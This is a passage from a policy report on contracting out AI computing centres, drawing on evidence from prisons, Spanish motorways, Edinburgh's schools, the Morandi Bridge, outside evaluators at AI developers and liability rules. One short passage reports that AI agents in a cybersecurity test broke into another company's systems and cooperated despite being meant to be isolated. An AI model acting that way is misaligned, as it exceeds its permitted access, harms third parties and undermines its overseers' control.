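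The evidence on what happened to quality is limited. Tennessee compared a private prison with two public ones over 15 months and counted 214 injuries to prisoners and staff at the private prison, against 21 and 51 at the others. The state still judged all three very good, and suggested that the private prison might have reported a larger share of its injuries.

In 1995 a riot broke out at an immigration detention centre in New Jersey run by ESMOR, a company that had won the contract with a low bid. The contract specified what types of workers to hire, but ESMOR found it could still hire people who had previously guarded goods in warehouses. It also gave its guards less training than the contract required. The model explains the hiring but not the lack of training, where the immigration service failed to enforce the contract.

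For other services, Hart and colleagues recommended contracting where the government can test the result. A government can buy weapons from private firms because it can specify how far a missile must fly. Hart and colleagues would not contract out foreign policy, because a government can't predict what it will need and would have to renegotiate whenever its policy changed.

A contract for an AI computing centre can cover only some of the protections the government may need. The government can specify and test chips, power supplies and fire doors, but it can't list every attack that thieves will try years into the contract, or every dangerous use that customers will find for a model. If it later wants more protection, it has to negotiate with an operator that knows moving to another site would be slow and expensive. Iossa and Martimort (2008) similarly concluded in *The Simple Micro-Economics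 of Public-Private Partnerships* that long contracts quickly become outdated in fast-moving sectors. They noted that British partnerships for specialised IT had often failed.

Competition can correct some cost-cutting, because a contractor that cuts too much loses income if customers can judge quality and change suppliers. A developer that rents chips will probably leave a site that can't protect its models, if it learns of the problem. But it has little reason to leave a site for accepting a reckless customer, since the resulting harm would fall on other people. Competition between computing centres therefore protects their customers better than it protects the public.

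### Building and maintaining under one contract

Defenders of partnerships reply that a company has less reason to build badly if it must also maintain the building for decades. Hart (2003), in *Incomplete Contracts and Public Ownership*, examined this argument by comparing two arrangements. In one, the government hires a firm to build a facility and later hires another to run it. In the other, one contractor does both jobs, as in most partnerships.

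Suppose a builder could spend an extra €1 million on better cooling pipes, which would save €3 million in repairs. A builder that leaves after construction gains nothing from this, so it won't spend the money unless the contract specifies the pipes. A builder that also maintains the site gains €2 million. But suppose it could also spend €1 million on a layout that needs fewer guards, which would save €3 million in wages though it would also make a break-in easier. The builder that stays gains €2 million from that as well, while the one that leaves has no reason to do it.

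Combining the jobs therefore encourages both durable work and harmful savings. Hart concluded that it works well when the government can specify the quality of the service but not the quality of the building, and badly in the reverse case. He tentatively suggested that hospitals might suit a combined contract, but prisons and schools might not. He also warned that the benefit could disappear if the government left details of the building out of the contract to save effort, because the contractor would then have more freedom to build cheaply.

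Iossa and Martimort focus on whether a better building costs less or more to run. A prison with clear lines of sight needs fewer guards, so a contractor that both builds and runs it has a reason to design it that way. Many early PFI schools, by contrast, had few windows, which cost more to maintain because vandals break them. Local authorities later wrote more detailed specifications, and the buildings improved.

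Their model shows how limited the benefit can be. Suppose each unit of building quality is worth 1 to the public and cuts running costs by 0.4. Under their assumptions about the cost of effort, the best level of effort is 1.4. A separate builder on a fixed fee chooses 0, and a combined contractor that bears all the running costs chooses 0.4, because it counts the lower costs but not the benefit to the public. If each unit of quality instead raises running costs by 0.4, the best level is 0.6, but both contractors choose 0.

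A combined contract probably improves site safety at a computing centre, because a battery fire would interrupt the operator's income. But the incentive has to reach the firm that does the work, and a builder whose liability ends after twelve years may not care about a fault that appears in year twenty. The project company for Edinburgh's schools had to maintain them as well as build them, but a wall still collapsed in 2016.

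System safety measures, such as separate networks for each customer, extra locked rooms and staff who check unusual activity, often make a centre more expensive to run. A contractor that both builds and runs the centre has no financial reason to add more of them than customers will pay for, so the public partner has to specify them in the contract.

### Safer motorways in Spain

The theory doesn't predict that partnerships will be less safe where a government can measure quality well. Spanish motorways are a useful test because the country has public and private motorways of similar design on one national network. In *The effects of Public Private Partnerships on road safety outcomes*, Albalate and Bel-Piñana compared accidents at 846 traffic-monitoring points on this network from 2008 to 2012.

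They divided the motorways into modern ones and first-generation ones, which the government had made in the 1980s by widening ordinary roads. They estimated the number of accidents with victims, and the number of victims, in each group for the same amount of traffic. Their regression controlled for the number of lanes, the proportion of heavy vehicles, rainfall, local income and several other factors. The table gives the coefficients from their preferred method, relative to modern public motorways. A coefficient of −1.210 means 70% fewer accidents, since e to the power of −1.210 is about 0.30.

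| Type of motorway | Share of network | Accidents with victims | Victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern, public | 67% | Baseline | Baseline |
| Modern, private toll road | 15% | −1.210 (70% fewer) | −0.983 (63% fewer) |
| First-generation, public | 9% | 0.837 (2.3 times as many) | 1.288 (3.6 times as many) |
| First-generation, privately managed | 9% | 0.860 (2.4 times as many) | 0.744 (2.1 times as many) |

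Modern private motorways were much safer than modern public ones. Among first-generation motorways, private management made no difference to the number of accidents, but the privately managed ones had about 42% fewer victims. Albalate and Bel-Piñana concluded that road design matters most for safety, and that any fair comparison has to match roads of similar design.

The size of the private advantage is uncertain. Their simplest version of the same type of regression put it at 34% fewer accidents on modern motorways, rather than 70%. No motorway in their data changed between public and private management during the five years, so they could only compare different roads, not the same road before and after a change. They say they cannot claim that private management caused the difference.

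Tolls could explain part of why private motorways look safer. Private toll motorways exclude mopeds and tractors, and drivers who avoid the toll take other roads, so some of the danger may move elsewhere. Albalate found in earlier research that free roads beside Spanish toll motorways had more accidents than those beside free motorways. Something similar could happen if a partly public computing centre screened its customers carefully and the rejected ones went to a less careful private centre.

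A follow-up, *Evaluation of the safety performance of PPPs* (Albalate, Bel and Bel-Piñana, 2022), supports the main finding with motorway data for the 50 Spanish provinces from 2003 to 2019. Both toll concessions and privately managed free motorways had lower accident rates than public ones. Only the toll concessions had less severe accidents.

Albalate and Bel-Piñana suggest four reasons why private operators might run safer roads. They earn more when a road attracts more drivers, they may have to pay compensation for a dangerous fault, some of them earn bonuses for safety, and regulators tend to watch them more strictly than public road managers. Albalate and Bel-Piñana also argue that a contract can specify the quality of a road and inspectors can easily measure it, so operators have little room to cut quality unnoticed. Computing centres share this advantage for site safety but mostly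 not for system safety, because few people outside the site can tell whether its security has become worse.

### Paying operators for fewer accidents

Some motorway contracts pay operators bonuses for good accident results. *Do Public Private Partnerships improve road safety?* (Rangel, Vassallo and colleagues, 2010) examined more than 50 contracts in 18 European countries and found such bonuses in six of the countries, including Spain, Portugal and the UK. Many other contracts set a minimum standard and penalise operators that miss it, which gives operators no reason to exceed it.

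The contract for the AP-46, a toll motorway in southern Spain, works as follows:

1. The government calculates the motorway's accident and death rates and compares them with the averages for toll motorways that carry similar traffic.
2. If both rates stay between 75% and 90% of the average for at least 90% of the first 35 years, the operator can collect tolls for one more year.
3. If both rates stay below 75% of the average for that long, it gets two more years.

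Comparing similar roads prevents the operator from earning a bonus just because cars become safer everywhere. But the reward comes very late. At an interest rate of 5%, a euro earned in 36 years is worth about 17 cents today. Other Spanish contracts pay a bonus every year, which probably has more influence on managers who will leave long before the concession ends.

Bonuses seem to be associated with fewer accidents. In *Analysis of Safety-Based Incentives in Public Private Partnerships. The Case of Spain*, Rangel and Vassallo studied 3,913 yearly records for stretches of motorway from 2007 to 2009. Toll motorways had about 20% fewer accidents than modern public motorways (coefficient −0.225). Safety incentives were associated with a further reduction of about 27% compared with stretches without them (coefficient −0.321).

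The result for incentives only just passed the usual test of statistical significance. Spain first put safety incentives into a concession in 2002, so the roads with incentives were probably newer, and the regression didn't control for road age. Rangel and Vassallo also had no data on the size of each bonus, so their study can't show whether larger bonuses work better.

Their results update a 2012 study they wrote with Blanca Arenas. According to Albalate and Bel-Piñana, that study used 2006 data and found fewer accidents, injuries and deaths on motorways with incentives. A 2013 study by the same group looked only at private motorways and found that incentives reduced accidents and injuries but not deaths. Deaths are much rarer than accidents, so a real effect on them would be harder to detect. It is also possible that the operators' measures prevented mostly minor crashes.

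### Why rare harms are harder to price

Motorway safety bonuses work because accidents happen often enough to show which roads are safer. In Albalate and Bel-Piñana's data, an average monitoring point recorded about 20 accidents with victims a year. At that rate, an average road would have about 100 over five years, and a road that was 25% safer would have about 75. If accidents happened independently, chance would typically move the total by about 10, so the difference would usually be detectable. The police record the accidents, so the operator can't improve its results by failing to report them.

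Serious thefts from an AI computing centre should be rare. Suppose a careful operator has a 1% chance each year of having a customer's model stolen, and a careless one has a 5% chance. The careless operator still has a 77% chance of going five years without a theft, compared with 95% for the careful one. A bonus for five years without a theft would therefore usually reward both. Even across seven careless sites, there would be about a 17% chance of no thefts in five years.

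A bonus for having no thefts could discourage the operator from investigating thoroughly. The operator may be the only party able to discover that someone has copied a model, and it would lose the bonus if it found a theft. If a customer's model causes harm years later in another country, a court may be unable to trace the harm to the site that trained it.

The public side could instead tie payment to events that happen often. It could hire specialists to try to break into the site several times a year, and pay the operator according to how quickly it detects them. It could also measure how long the operator takes to install urgent security updates. These measures would give the operator regular feedback and, if the penalties were large enough, a financial reason to act on it.

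However, operators will concentrate on whatever the contract rewards. Hart and colleagues cite the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, who showed that strong rewards for one goal can lead people to neglect others. For example, an operator that knows the specialists always attack the network at night could put its best staff on the night shift. Varying the tests would help, but would make it harder to agree in advance on what counts as a pass.

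### What compute contracts count

Contracts for computing usually measure access time, the hours of computing the buyer receives, and uptime, the percentage of time the machines work. An operator that promises 99% uptime can be offline for about 88 hours a year. The EU will pay its gigafactories for access time.

Both measures support site safety, because fires, floods and power failures stop the machines. But they can work against system safety. If a site earned €500 million a year and lost income in proportion to its time offline, shutting down for 12 hours to install an urgent security update would cost it nearly €700,000, while delaying the update by a week would cost it nothing unless an intruder got in.

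A contract can avoid this by not counting security shutdowns as downtime. It would then have to define them narrowly enough that the operator couldn't use the exemption to excuse ordinary breakdowns. It could require the operator to publish the reason for each shutdown, or to get the public buyer's agreement afterwards.

A ministry that ran its own centre would have a milder form of this problem, because its managers would also want to report high uptime but wouldn't personally keep the income. In a purely private centre, the incentive would be as strong as in a partnership, and only the customers could negotiate an exception.

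### The developer's duties under the AI Act

If the contract doesn't cover system safety, the law still may. The AI Act assigns its duties for models to the provider, meaning the company, person or public body that develops a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name.

The strictest of these duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", those capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A customer using 75,000 H100 chips at 40% of peak speed could reach that figure in about four days, so a medium-sized gigafactory could train many such models in a year.

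Providers of these models must test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and provide adequate cybersecurity for the models and their physical infrastructure. The cybersecurity duty therefore covers the computing centre, but it binds the developer, not the company that runs the centre. A developer that rents chips can fulfil this duty only by choosing a secure site and negotiating suitable terms with the operator. A large developer may well get the terms it wants, while a start-up may have to accept the standard contract.

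In the Act, "operator" means providers, importers, distributors and others who supply or use AI systems, not companies that only host other people's machines or rent out chips. If thieves copied a model from such a company's site, the European Commission could ask the developer why it had chosen a site with weak security, but it couldn't enforce these duties against the site's owner. Thefts during training are harder still to address, because much of the Act applies only once a model is on the market.

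Once the Act's rules on high-risk systems take effect, a site operator that never sells a model may still have duties if it uses AI as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, for example to control cooling or detect fires. Those duties would cover that AI, not the models that customers train at the site.

A partnership can provide stronger accountability for security than a purely private centre. Under the gigafactory tender, the operator owes both EuroHPC JU and its customers protection against unauthorised access, so a public body can object to weak security even if no customer does. But the contract can't make the operator responsible for how customers use their models after the models leave the site.

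In a national model programme, a ministry may pay a private company to train a model. Whichever of them releases the model under its own name is the provider and owes the duties. The ministry can owe those duties even if its staff never handled the model, and the company can owe them even if taxpayers paid for all of the training.

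## Who inspects the work

A duty in a contract or in the AI Act has little effect unless someone checks whether the company is meeting it. In a partnership, half a dozen parties may have reason to check, and each may assume that another is doing it. This happened at 17 schools in Edinburgh, where nobody made sure that the builders had tied the walls together properly. At the Morandi Bridge in Genoa, a sister company of the motorway's operator did the inspections. Both cases are about site safety. For system safety, the best comparison is the outside evaluation of AI developers, which expanded quickly in 2026.

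### How inspection leaves the public body

When a council builds a school in the traditional way, it hires an architect to design it and a builder to put it up. The architect works for the council and visits the site to compare the work with the drawings. The council can also employ a clerk of works, an inspector who is on site most days and checks materials and workmanship. Neither the architect nor the clerk shares in the builder's profit.

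Under a PFI contract, the checking typically moves down a chain:

1. The council signs a contract that makes the project company responsible for a sound building. It may comment on the design, but it often keeps no inspector on site.
2. The project company passes the construction to the builder, along with the duty to check it.
3. The builder hires the architect and the bricklaying firms, inspects their work and reports that the building is finished.
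4. An independent certifier, whom the council and the project company usually appoint together, declares that the building meets the contract's completion tests. The council then starts to pay.

Everyone in this chain has a reason to rely on someone else. The council expects the project company to be careful because the company loses income if the building closes. The project company relies on the builder's guarantee, the builder on its subcontractors' paperwork, and the certifier on the builder's paperwork. The final certificate can seem to reflect several separate checks even if only the bricklayers have seen the inside of a wall.

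Some councils deliberately avoided inspecting the work. John Cole, the architect who led the inquiry into the Edinburgh schools, told the committee behind the Scottish Parliament's *School infrastructure* (2017) that legal advisers had warned public bodies about contributory negligence. If a council's inspector looked at a wall and missed a fault, the project company could argue that the council shared the blame and should bear part of the cost. Not inspecting protected the council's claim to compensation, but it made faults more likely to go unnoticed.

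### The Edinburgh schools

On the morning of 29 January 2016, after a storm, about nine tons of masonry fell from an outside wall of Oxgangs Primary School onto a footpath. The school day had not started, and nobody was hurt. Oxgangs was one of 17 schools that a project company, Edinburgh Schools Partnership, provided for the City of Edinburgh Council.

The wall had two layers, joined across a gap by metal ties. Each tie should reach at least 50 mm into the outer layer's mortar. Structural engineers found that the builders had left the gap too wide and that many of the ties would have been too short even for a gap of the right width. If a tie reaches exactly 50 mm into the mortar when the gap is correct, it reaches only 15 mm when the gap is 35 mm too wide, and a strong wind can pull the outer layer away. The engineers concluded that the wind that morning could not have brought down a properly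 built wall.

Pupils returned to Oxgangs the following Tuesday. Engineers looked at the walls of the other 16 schools without opening them up and advised that the buildings were safe. But missing wall ties can't be seen from outside, and when engineers opened the walls, they found similar faults in all 17 schools. Contractors repairing Oxgangs also discovered that the ties fixing the masonry to the steel frame were missing, so a wall could have fallen into a classroom. On 8 April the council decided to close all 17 schools, which left about 7,600 primary and secondary pupils and 740 nursery children without their usual buildings.

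Cole's inquiry reported in February 2017. He and the other witnesses who spoke to the Scottish Parliament's committee described a long list of people who might have noticed the problem:

| Who could have checked | What happened |
|---|---|
| Bricklayers | The industry paid them by the number of bricks they laid, so stopping to fit ties cost them money |
| Builder | It built the inner layer first to get a dry interior sooner, which made it harder to fix the ties properly |
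| Maintenance firm | It had little influence on the design or the construction |
| Project company | It relied on the builder to check the quality of the work |
| Independent certifier | It certified completion but did not inspect each wall before the builder closed it |
| Building standards officers | Many of their visits were mainly about drainage |
| Council | It had nobody responsible for checking the construction on its behalf |

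The certifier decided whether each school met the contract's conditions for completion, based on occasional visits and a review of documents. It was not there to supervise the builder or examine the brickwork as it went up. The council had taken the certifier's role as assurance that someone independent was looking after quality. Cole thought a certifier with such a limited task couldn't replace the client's own inspector.

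The scope of the certifier's checks probably mattered more than the frequency of its visits. Suppose a section of wall stays open for two working days before the builder closes it, and a certifier visits on one working day in every 20. The certifier then has a 10% chance of seeing any particular section while it is open. With 40 independent chances like this, the probability of missing all of them would be only about 1.5% (0.9 to the power of 40). Even monthly visits should therefore reveal a fault as widespread as the one in Edinburgh, provided that the certifier's job includes looking at ties. A fault in only one or two walls would be much harder to find without someone on site every day.

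The council also allowed schools to open without a completion certificate from the building standards service. The law requires this certificate, which is separate from the certifier's declaration. Two of the schools never received one, and a third got its certificate about seven years after pupils moved in. Neither the project company nor the council made sure this public check had happened before pupils used the buildings.

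Three walls had already collapsed elsewhere in Scotland in January 2012 for the same reasons, but nobody responded by checking schools across the country. The committee asked the Scottish Government to require public bodies to tell each other about building faults that put users at serious risk.

### Was private finance to blame?

Cole blamed the way councils and companies had used private finance, not private finance itself. He saw no reason why a well-managed, privately financed building should be worse than any other. But he wrote that aspects of how the partnership was implemented "did increase the risk of poor quality design and construction" (quoted in The Edinburgh Reporter's *The Cole Report blames poor workmanship for defects in Edinburgh schools*, 2017). He added that Edinburgh's approach was typical of the time.

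The committee agreed that the funding method had not caused the defects, and focused on the clients. It was surprised to hear that some councils had deliberately minimised their responsibility for the safety of their schools. It also objected to contracts that separated councils from the designers of their buildings, because an architect who works for the builder may find it harder to warn the council about bad work.

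Evidence from other councils supports Cole's distinction. South Lanarkshire Council put its own senior architect and a full-time clerk of works on its partnership schools. Edinburgh used its own professional staff on later partnership schools and told the committee that the same problems had not appeared there. The Institution of Civil Engineers knew of councils that had employed clerks of works on every site, whatever the funding method, and had avoided Edinburgh's faults. These are the councils' and engineers' own accounts, and nobody compared matched groups of schools with and without inspectors. Still, they suggest that a council can use private finance and keep its own inspector.

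Traditional public building has similar weaknesses. The engineers said that public and private clients were cutting site supervision to save money. Cole had heard of other buildings without wall ties and thought the problem went well beyond schools. The committee heard that councils spent less on maintaining the schools they owned than project companies spent on theirs.

Giving one company both construction and maintenance didn't provide the safeguard that defenders of partnerships had promised. In Edinburgh, the builder could have prevented the fault, but it soon sold its shares in the project company and was no longer an owner when the wall fell. The maintenance firm had little say during construction, and the lenders didn't discover the fault.

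The committee recommended that every public building project have a clerk of works reporting to the client, unless there was a clear reason to use another method. The Scottish Government preferred guidance to a legal requirement. An Aberdeenshire official warned that a clerk of works would not fix bad design or construction. The Accounts Commission, which oversees the auditing of Scottish councils, discussed the case in an Audit Scotland report and stressed that councils, as clients, must make sure someone scrutinises the work and everyone's role is clear. A statement accompanying the committee's findings, printed in The Construction Index, said that nobody can contract out responsibility for public safety.

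### The Morandi Bridge

An inspector doesn't help much if they depend on the company that would have to pay for repairs. On 14 August 2018, part of the Morandi Bridge, which carried a motorway over Genoa, collapsed during a storm and killed 43 people. Autostrade per l'Italia ran the motorway under a concession from the Italian state. The Benetton family controlled Autostrade through a holding company, Atlantia.

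Autostrade used Spea, an engineering company in the same group, to inspect its bridges. If Spea reported that a bridge needed urgent work, Autostrade would have to pay for it and might lose tolls while lanes were closed. The infrastructure ministry supervised the concession but relied heavily on information from Autostrade. Most of the knowledge about the bridges therefore stayed within one group, even though the supervisor, operator and inspection firm were formally separate.

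The bridge was hard to inspect. Its deck hung from a few stays made of steel cables inside concrete, so inspectors could not see corrosion of the cables from outside, much like the missing ties in Edinburgh. In 2020, court-appointed experts concluded that corrosion near the top of one stay, at pier 9, had started the collapse, and that proper checks and maintenance would very probably have prevented it. The operator, while still state-owned, had strengthened the stays at pier 11 in the early 1990s, but not those at pier 9. By 2018 it had planned to strengthen those too, and the ministry had approved the project, but the bridge collapsed before the work began.

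Gianni Mion, a former head of the Benetton family's holding company, told the court in 2023 that he had asked at a 2010 meeting who certified the bridge's safety. He said a senior manager at Autostrade, the operator, answered that the company certified it itself. Mion said he was worried but did not take it further.

On 16 July 2026, after a trial that began in 2022, a court in Genoa convicted 32 people over the Morandi bridge collapse. Savonanews' *Ponte Morandi, tutti i dettagli della sentenza* (2026) lists sentences totalling more than 177 years for people from the operator, the inspection firm and the ministry. The judges acquitted 24 others, and one defendant had died. The convictions were for negligently causing the collapse and, depending on the person, negligent or vehicular homicide. The longest sentence went to Giovanni Castellucci, the operator's former chief executive, who received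 12 years according to the South China Morning Post's *Ex-Italian highway chief jailed for 12 years over Genoa bridge disaster* (2026). The judges had 90 days to file their written reasons. Under Italian law, the convictions don't become final until the defendants have used up their appeals.

The verdict shows that a partnership's many contracts don't necessarily protect the people involved from punishment. But it came almost eight years after the collapse, and Parodi (2026), in *Verdicts awaited in trial over Italy’s Genoa bridge collapse*, describes the case as a symbol of how slowly Italy's complex criminal trials move. Prosecution can punish people for failing to inspect properly, but it comes too late to be a substitute for inspection.

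In 2019, Italy's Court of Auditors criticised the state for extending motorway concessions without competition and called for closer public control of operators' investment and maintenance. The state had handed over the roads without keeping enough capacity to check them, so the problem went beyond one careless company. Italy has since created ANSFISA, a national agency that supervises the safety of railways, roads and motorways.

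The bridge also shows the limits of the Spanish evidence that private motorways are safer. That evidence rests on crash counts, and an operator could have an excellent accident record for years while neglecting a bridge. In this case, nobody outside the operator's group had a similar measure of the corrosion inside the bridge's stays.

The inspector needs to be independent of whoever pays for the repairs, public or private. Public ownership does not ensure this by itself. After a dispute with the government, Atlantia sold its controlling stake in Autostrade to investors led by a state-controlled lender. If a state-owned operator inspected its own bridges, the state would have a financial reason to delay expensive repairs.

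### Outside evaluators at AI companies

AI developers mostly test their own models. In 2026 some gave outsiders much deeper access, on terms they negotiated with each evaluator.

In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, said it had given six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. METR has said it doesn't accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has used free model access and computing credits from them.

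OpenAI published *Our first phase of embedded assessments* in November 2026. The company signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each of which works on an agreed subject and publishes its own findings. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. In 2025, OpenAI said that it offered to pay outside assessors, that some declined, and that payment never depended on the result.

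The British government runs the UK AI Security Institute with public money. Developers voluntarily let it test their models, often before release, and it decides what to publish. The institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) includes results from a pre-release version of an Anthropic model. The institute is a research body, so it can't punish a developer that refuses access.

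The United States has a similar testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in the Commerce Department. An executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The terms are hard to judge because the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework in early November, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

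Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models under the AI Act, appoint independent experts to help, demand access to a model, and fine a company that refuses.

| Inspector | Who appoints it | Who pays | What the inspected company can hold back | Who may publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk of works | The public client | The public client | Little, if the inspector is on site daily | The public client |
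| Independent certifier | Usually the council and project company | The parties to the contract | Depends on the certifier's contract | The certifier reports to the parties |
| Spea, at the Morandi Bridge | The operator | The operator | The inspector belonged to the same group | The operator's group controlled the reports |
| METR, at Anthropic | Anthropic, by agreement | Mainly METR's donors | Narrow redactions | METR |
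| OpenAI's four assessors | OpenAI, by agreement | Terms may differ by assessor | Confidential information; it can also ask for delays | Each assessor |
| UK AI Security Institute | The British government, with the developer's consent | Taxpayers | Anything it doesn't agree to share | The institute |
| US testing body | The US government, under a voluntary framework | Taxpayers | Terms undisclosed | Terms undisclosed |
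| European Commission | EU law | Mainly the EU budget | Little, since it can fine a refusal | The Commission, which must protect trade secrets |

Anthropic compared METR's staff to resident bank examiners, the officials who work inside large American banks, but the two differ in their powers. A public agency appoints bank examiners, the law gives them a right to see a bank's records, and the agency can order the bank to change what it does. METR has access because Anthropic agreed to it. But METR can publish its findings, while bank examiners' findings are mostly confidential. In Bovens's terms, METR can question the company and judge it in public, but any consequence has to come from someone else, such as a regulator, a customer or the press.

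Even narrow redactions can remove much of the important evidence. In November 2026 METR published an assessment of how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, arguing that it could help other developers speed up. This may be a good reason, since publishing a faster way to build powerful AI could be dangerous. But the redactions mean that readers have to trust METR's judgement on the most important points. A public regulator with a duty of confidentiality could read the full version and check whether the redactions were justified.

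METR said publicly that Anthropic's August risk report understated the acceleration, which is some evidence that access has not made METR timid. Spea had much less freedom, since it belonged to the group it was inspecting. Evaluators still face a subtler pressure, because a developer can decline to renew their access. Only a few organisations have the skills for this work, and METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a blind spot in its methods could affect both.

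Limiting assessments to agreed subjects creates the same risk that Edinburgh's council ran with its certifier. The four organisations assessing OpenAI cover only the subjects in their agreements, but people may assume that together they cover every serious danger. If none of the agreements includes, say, the physical security of the computers that hold the models, there may be nobody checking it.

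METR has also investigated an incident. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR reported in August that many agents that were supposed to be isolated had cooperated. California later sued OpenAI over the break-in. METR's inquiry was quick and public, but it needed OpenAI's records of what the agents had done. A company with no duty to keep or share such records could make a similar inquiry impossible.

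The incident matters for partnerships because the danger came from what the agents were doing. The computers could have been working normally, so an inspector checking the cooling, locks and uptime might have found nothing wrong.

### Who would inspect a national compute site?

None of the agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce or Goodfire covers inspecting a national computing centre. These evaluators can examine only what the developer allows. If Anthropic rented part of an EU gigafactory, METR might be able to examine how Anthropic's staff used the machines, but it would have no right to question the site's guards and engineers, who work for the consortium. If a start-up without any evaluators trained a model there, METR would have no role.

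The European Commission could question the start-up under the AI Act, but mostly after the model was on the market. EuroHPC JU's technical auditors would visit the building to check the site, not its customers' models. Both public bodies could therefore miss a model that the start-up was still training, and each could reasonably believe that the other was responsible for it.

National cybersecurity authorities may fill part of the gap. Under NIS2, they can inspect large data centre operators on site and order security audits. Their independence from the operator and their legal powers give them an advantage over evaluators who depend on an invitation. However, they oversee network and system security, so they could question weak protection against theft but would not normally ask whether a customer's model could help someone make a weapon.

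An operator will probably also hire an auditor to certify its information security. Such certificates are common in the industry and useful to customers. But the operator chooses and pays the auditor and decides which systems the audit covers, and customers often see only the certificate or a summary. A minister who relied on the certificate would need to know what the audit left out, just as Edinburgh's council should have known what its certifier did not check.

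The value of the gigafactories' yearly audit reports depends heavily on who writes them. If a hosting entity could use a company from its own group, as Autostrade did, EuroHPC JU would nominally get an independent check, but with the same conflict of interest as in Genoa.

A single inspection is less useful for a computing centre than for a school. A school wall with properly fitted ties normally stays that way, but an engineer can in a few minutes change the settings that separate two customers' networks. An audit before opening can confirm only that the separation works on that day. Between audits, the public partner would need either its own inspectors or records of changes that the operator can't edit without detection.

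Some parts of a computing centre do resemble Edinburgh's walls. Cables under floors and some locks and sensors are hard to reach once the machines are running. A public inspector could check them during construction without interrupting anyone's work. After opening, the same check might mean switching off equipment that earns money every hour, so the operator would have a reason to resist it.

Resident inspectors would cost little compared with the sites. Suppose EuroHPC JU placed six at each of the seven planned gigafactories, as many as METR has at Anthropic, and each cost €200,000 a year. The 42 inspectors would cost €8.4 million a year, or €42 million over five years. That is about 4% of the €1 billion that the EU has firmly committed, and about 0.15% of the cost of the seven sites if each costs €4 billion. Finding 42 qualified people might be harder than paying them, since AI companies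 want to hire the same people.

South Korea has an AI safety institute, but outsiders can't tell whether the national centre's project company must let the institute in. In Britain's growth zones, government help with a grid connection does not by itself oblige a private data centre's owner to let in the UK AI Security Institute.

The US Department of Energy has an arrangement closer to what a national compute site would need. Its Office of Enterprise Assessments inspects safety and security at the department's sites and reports separately from the managers who run them. It could inspect the laboratories that take part in the Genesis Mission. The office is part of the department it inspects, so it is less independent than an outside regulator, but it has a public mandate and can go onto the sites. It may be unable to inspect private data centres on land leased from the department unless the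 leases give it access.

The seven gigafactories would also need a way to share what inspectors find. After walls collapsed in Scotland in 2012, a warning could have led councils to the faulty walls in Edinburgh four years before they were found, but nobody had a duty to pass it on. A consortium that discovers a weakness in its security has commercial reasons to keep quiet. EuroHPC JU will have a contract with all seven, so it is in the best position to warn the other six.

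## Who pays when harm is done

Inspectors will miss some faults, and when one injures people or lets in a thief, somebody has to bear the cost. Making the responsible company pay compensates the victims and gives every company a reason to be careful. But this works only if the company has the money, and a project company has little. Limited liability, the rule that shareholders can lose only their stake, encourages people to invest in risky projects. It also means that victims or taxpayers bear the cost of any harm the company can't pay for.

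### A company with little to lose

Lawyers call a company judgment-proof when it can't pay what a court orders. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed how this affects a company's behaviour before any accident happens. Suppose a company spends x on care, and the probability of an accident, p(x), falls as it spends more. An accident would do harm h. The best choice for society minimises the cost of care plus the expected harm:

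x + p(x) × h

A company that must pay for any accident it causes still can't pay more than its assets, y. It therefore minimises a smaller sum, in which min(h, y) means whichever of the two is lower:

x + p(x) × min(h, y)

Suppose an AI computing centre has a 1% chance of an accident that would cause €10 billion of harm. A precaution costing €20 million would halve that risk. The project company has assets of €400 million.

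| | Society | Project company |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the accident happens | €10 billion | €400 million |
| Expected loss without the precaution (1%) | €100 million | €4 million |
| Expected loss with the precaution (0.5%) | €50 million | €2 million |
| Saving from the precaution | €50 million | €2 million |
| Cost of the precaution | €20 million | €20 million |
| Net result | Gain of €30 million | Loss of €18 million |

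The company would need at least €4 billion in assets for the precaution to pay for itself. South Korea's project company, with 400 billion won of share capital, would be in a similar position if an accident caused 10 trillion won of harm.

A company that can choose any level of care may still spend something on it. If doubling that spending always halved the risk, the most profitable amount for the company would be proportional to the square root of what it could lose. The company in the example could lose only 4% of the harm, so it would spend a fifth of what it would if it bore all the harm, and run five times the risk.

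A real company has more to lose than its current assets. A serious accident could also end its future profits and damage any reputation its sponsors have in other markets. If these losses came to another €1 billion, the precaution would save the company €7 million instead of €2 million, which is still less than the precaution costs.

Shavell also showed that such companies take on too many risky projects. Suppose the centre would earn its owners €50 million and benefit nobody else. The company would build it, because its own expected loss is only €4 million. Society would be better off without it, since the expected harm is €100 million without the precaution. With the precaution, the expected harm falls to €50 million, but adding the precaution's €20 million cost brings the total to €70 million, which is still more than the centre would earn.

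The problem is smaller if the law makes a company pay only when it was negligent. A company that takes proper care then owes nothing, so the precaution would save it €4 million instead of €2 million and pay for itself at assets of €2 billion instead of €4 billion. But a court has to be able to tell what proper care was, and courts have long experience with fire doors but very little with protecting a model's weights. A negligence rule also does nothing to discourage careful companies from taking on risky projects, because they don't pay for the harm that remains.

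### Insurance and guarantees

Insurance could cover damages that a company can't afford to pay, but a company with few assets has little reason to buy it. A fair premium for €10 billion of cover at a 1% risk is €100 million. Only €4 million of that would cover the company's own losses, and the other €96 million would cover harm that victims would otherwise bear.

If the law required the company to insure fully, its incentive to take the precaution would depend on whether the insurer could verify it. If the insurer could, taking the precaution would cut the premium from €100 million to €50 million, so the company would spend the €20 million. If the insurer couldn't, it would charge the same either way, and the company would have even less reason to take care than before, because its own assets would no longer be at risk.

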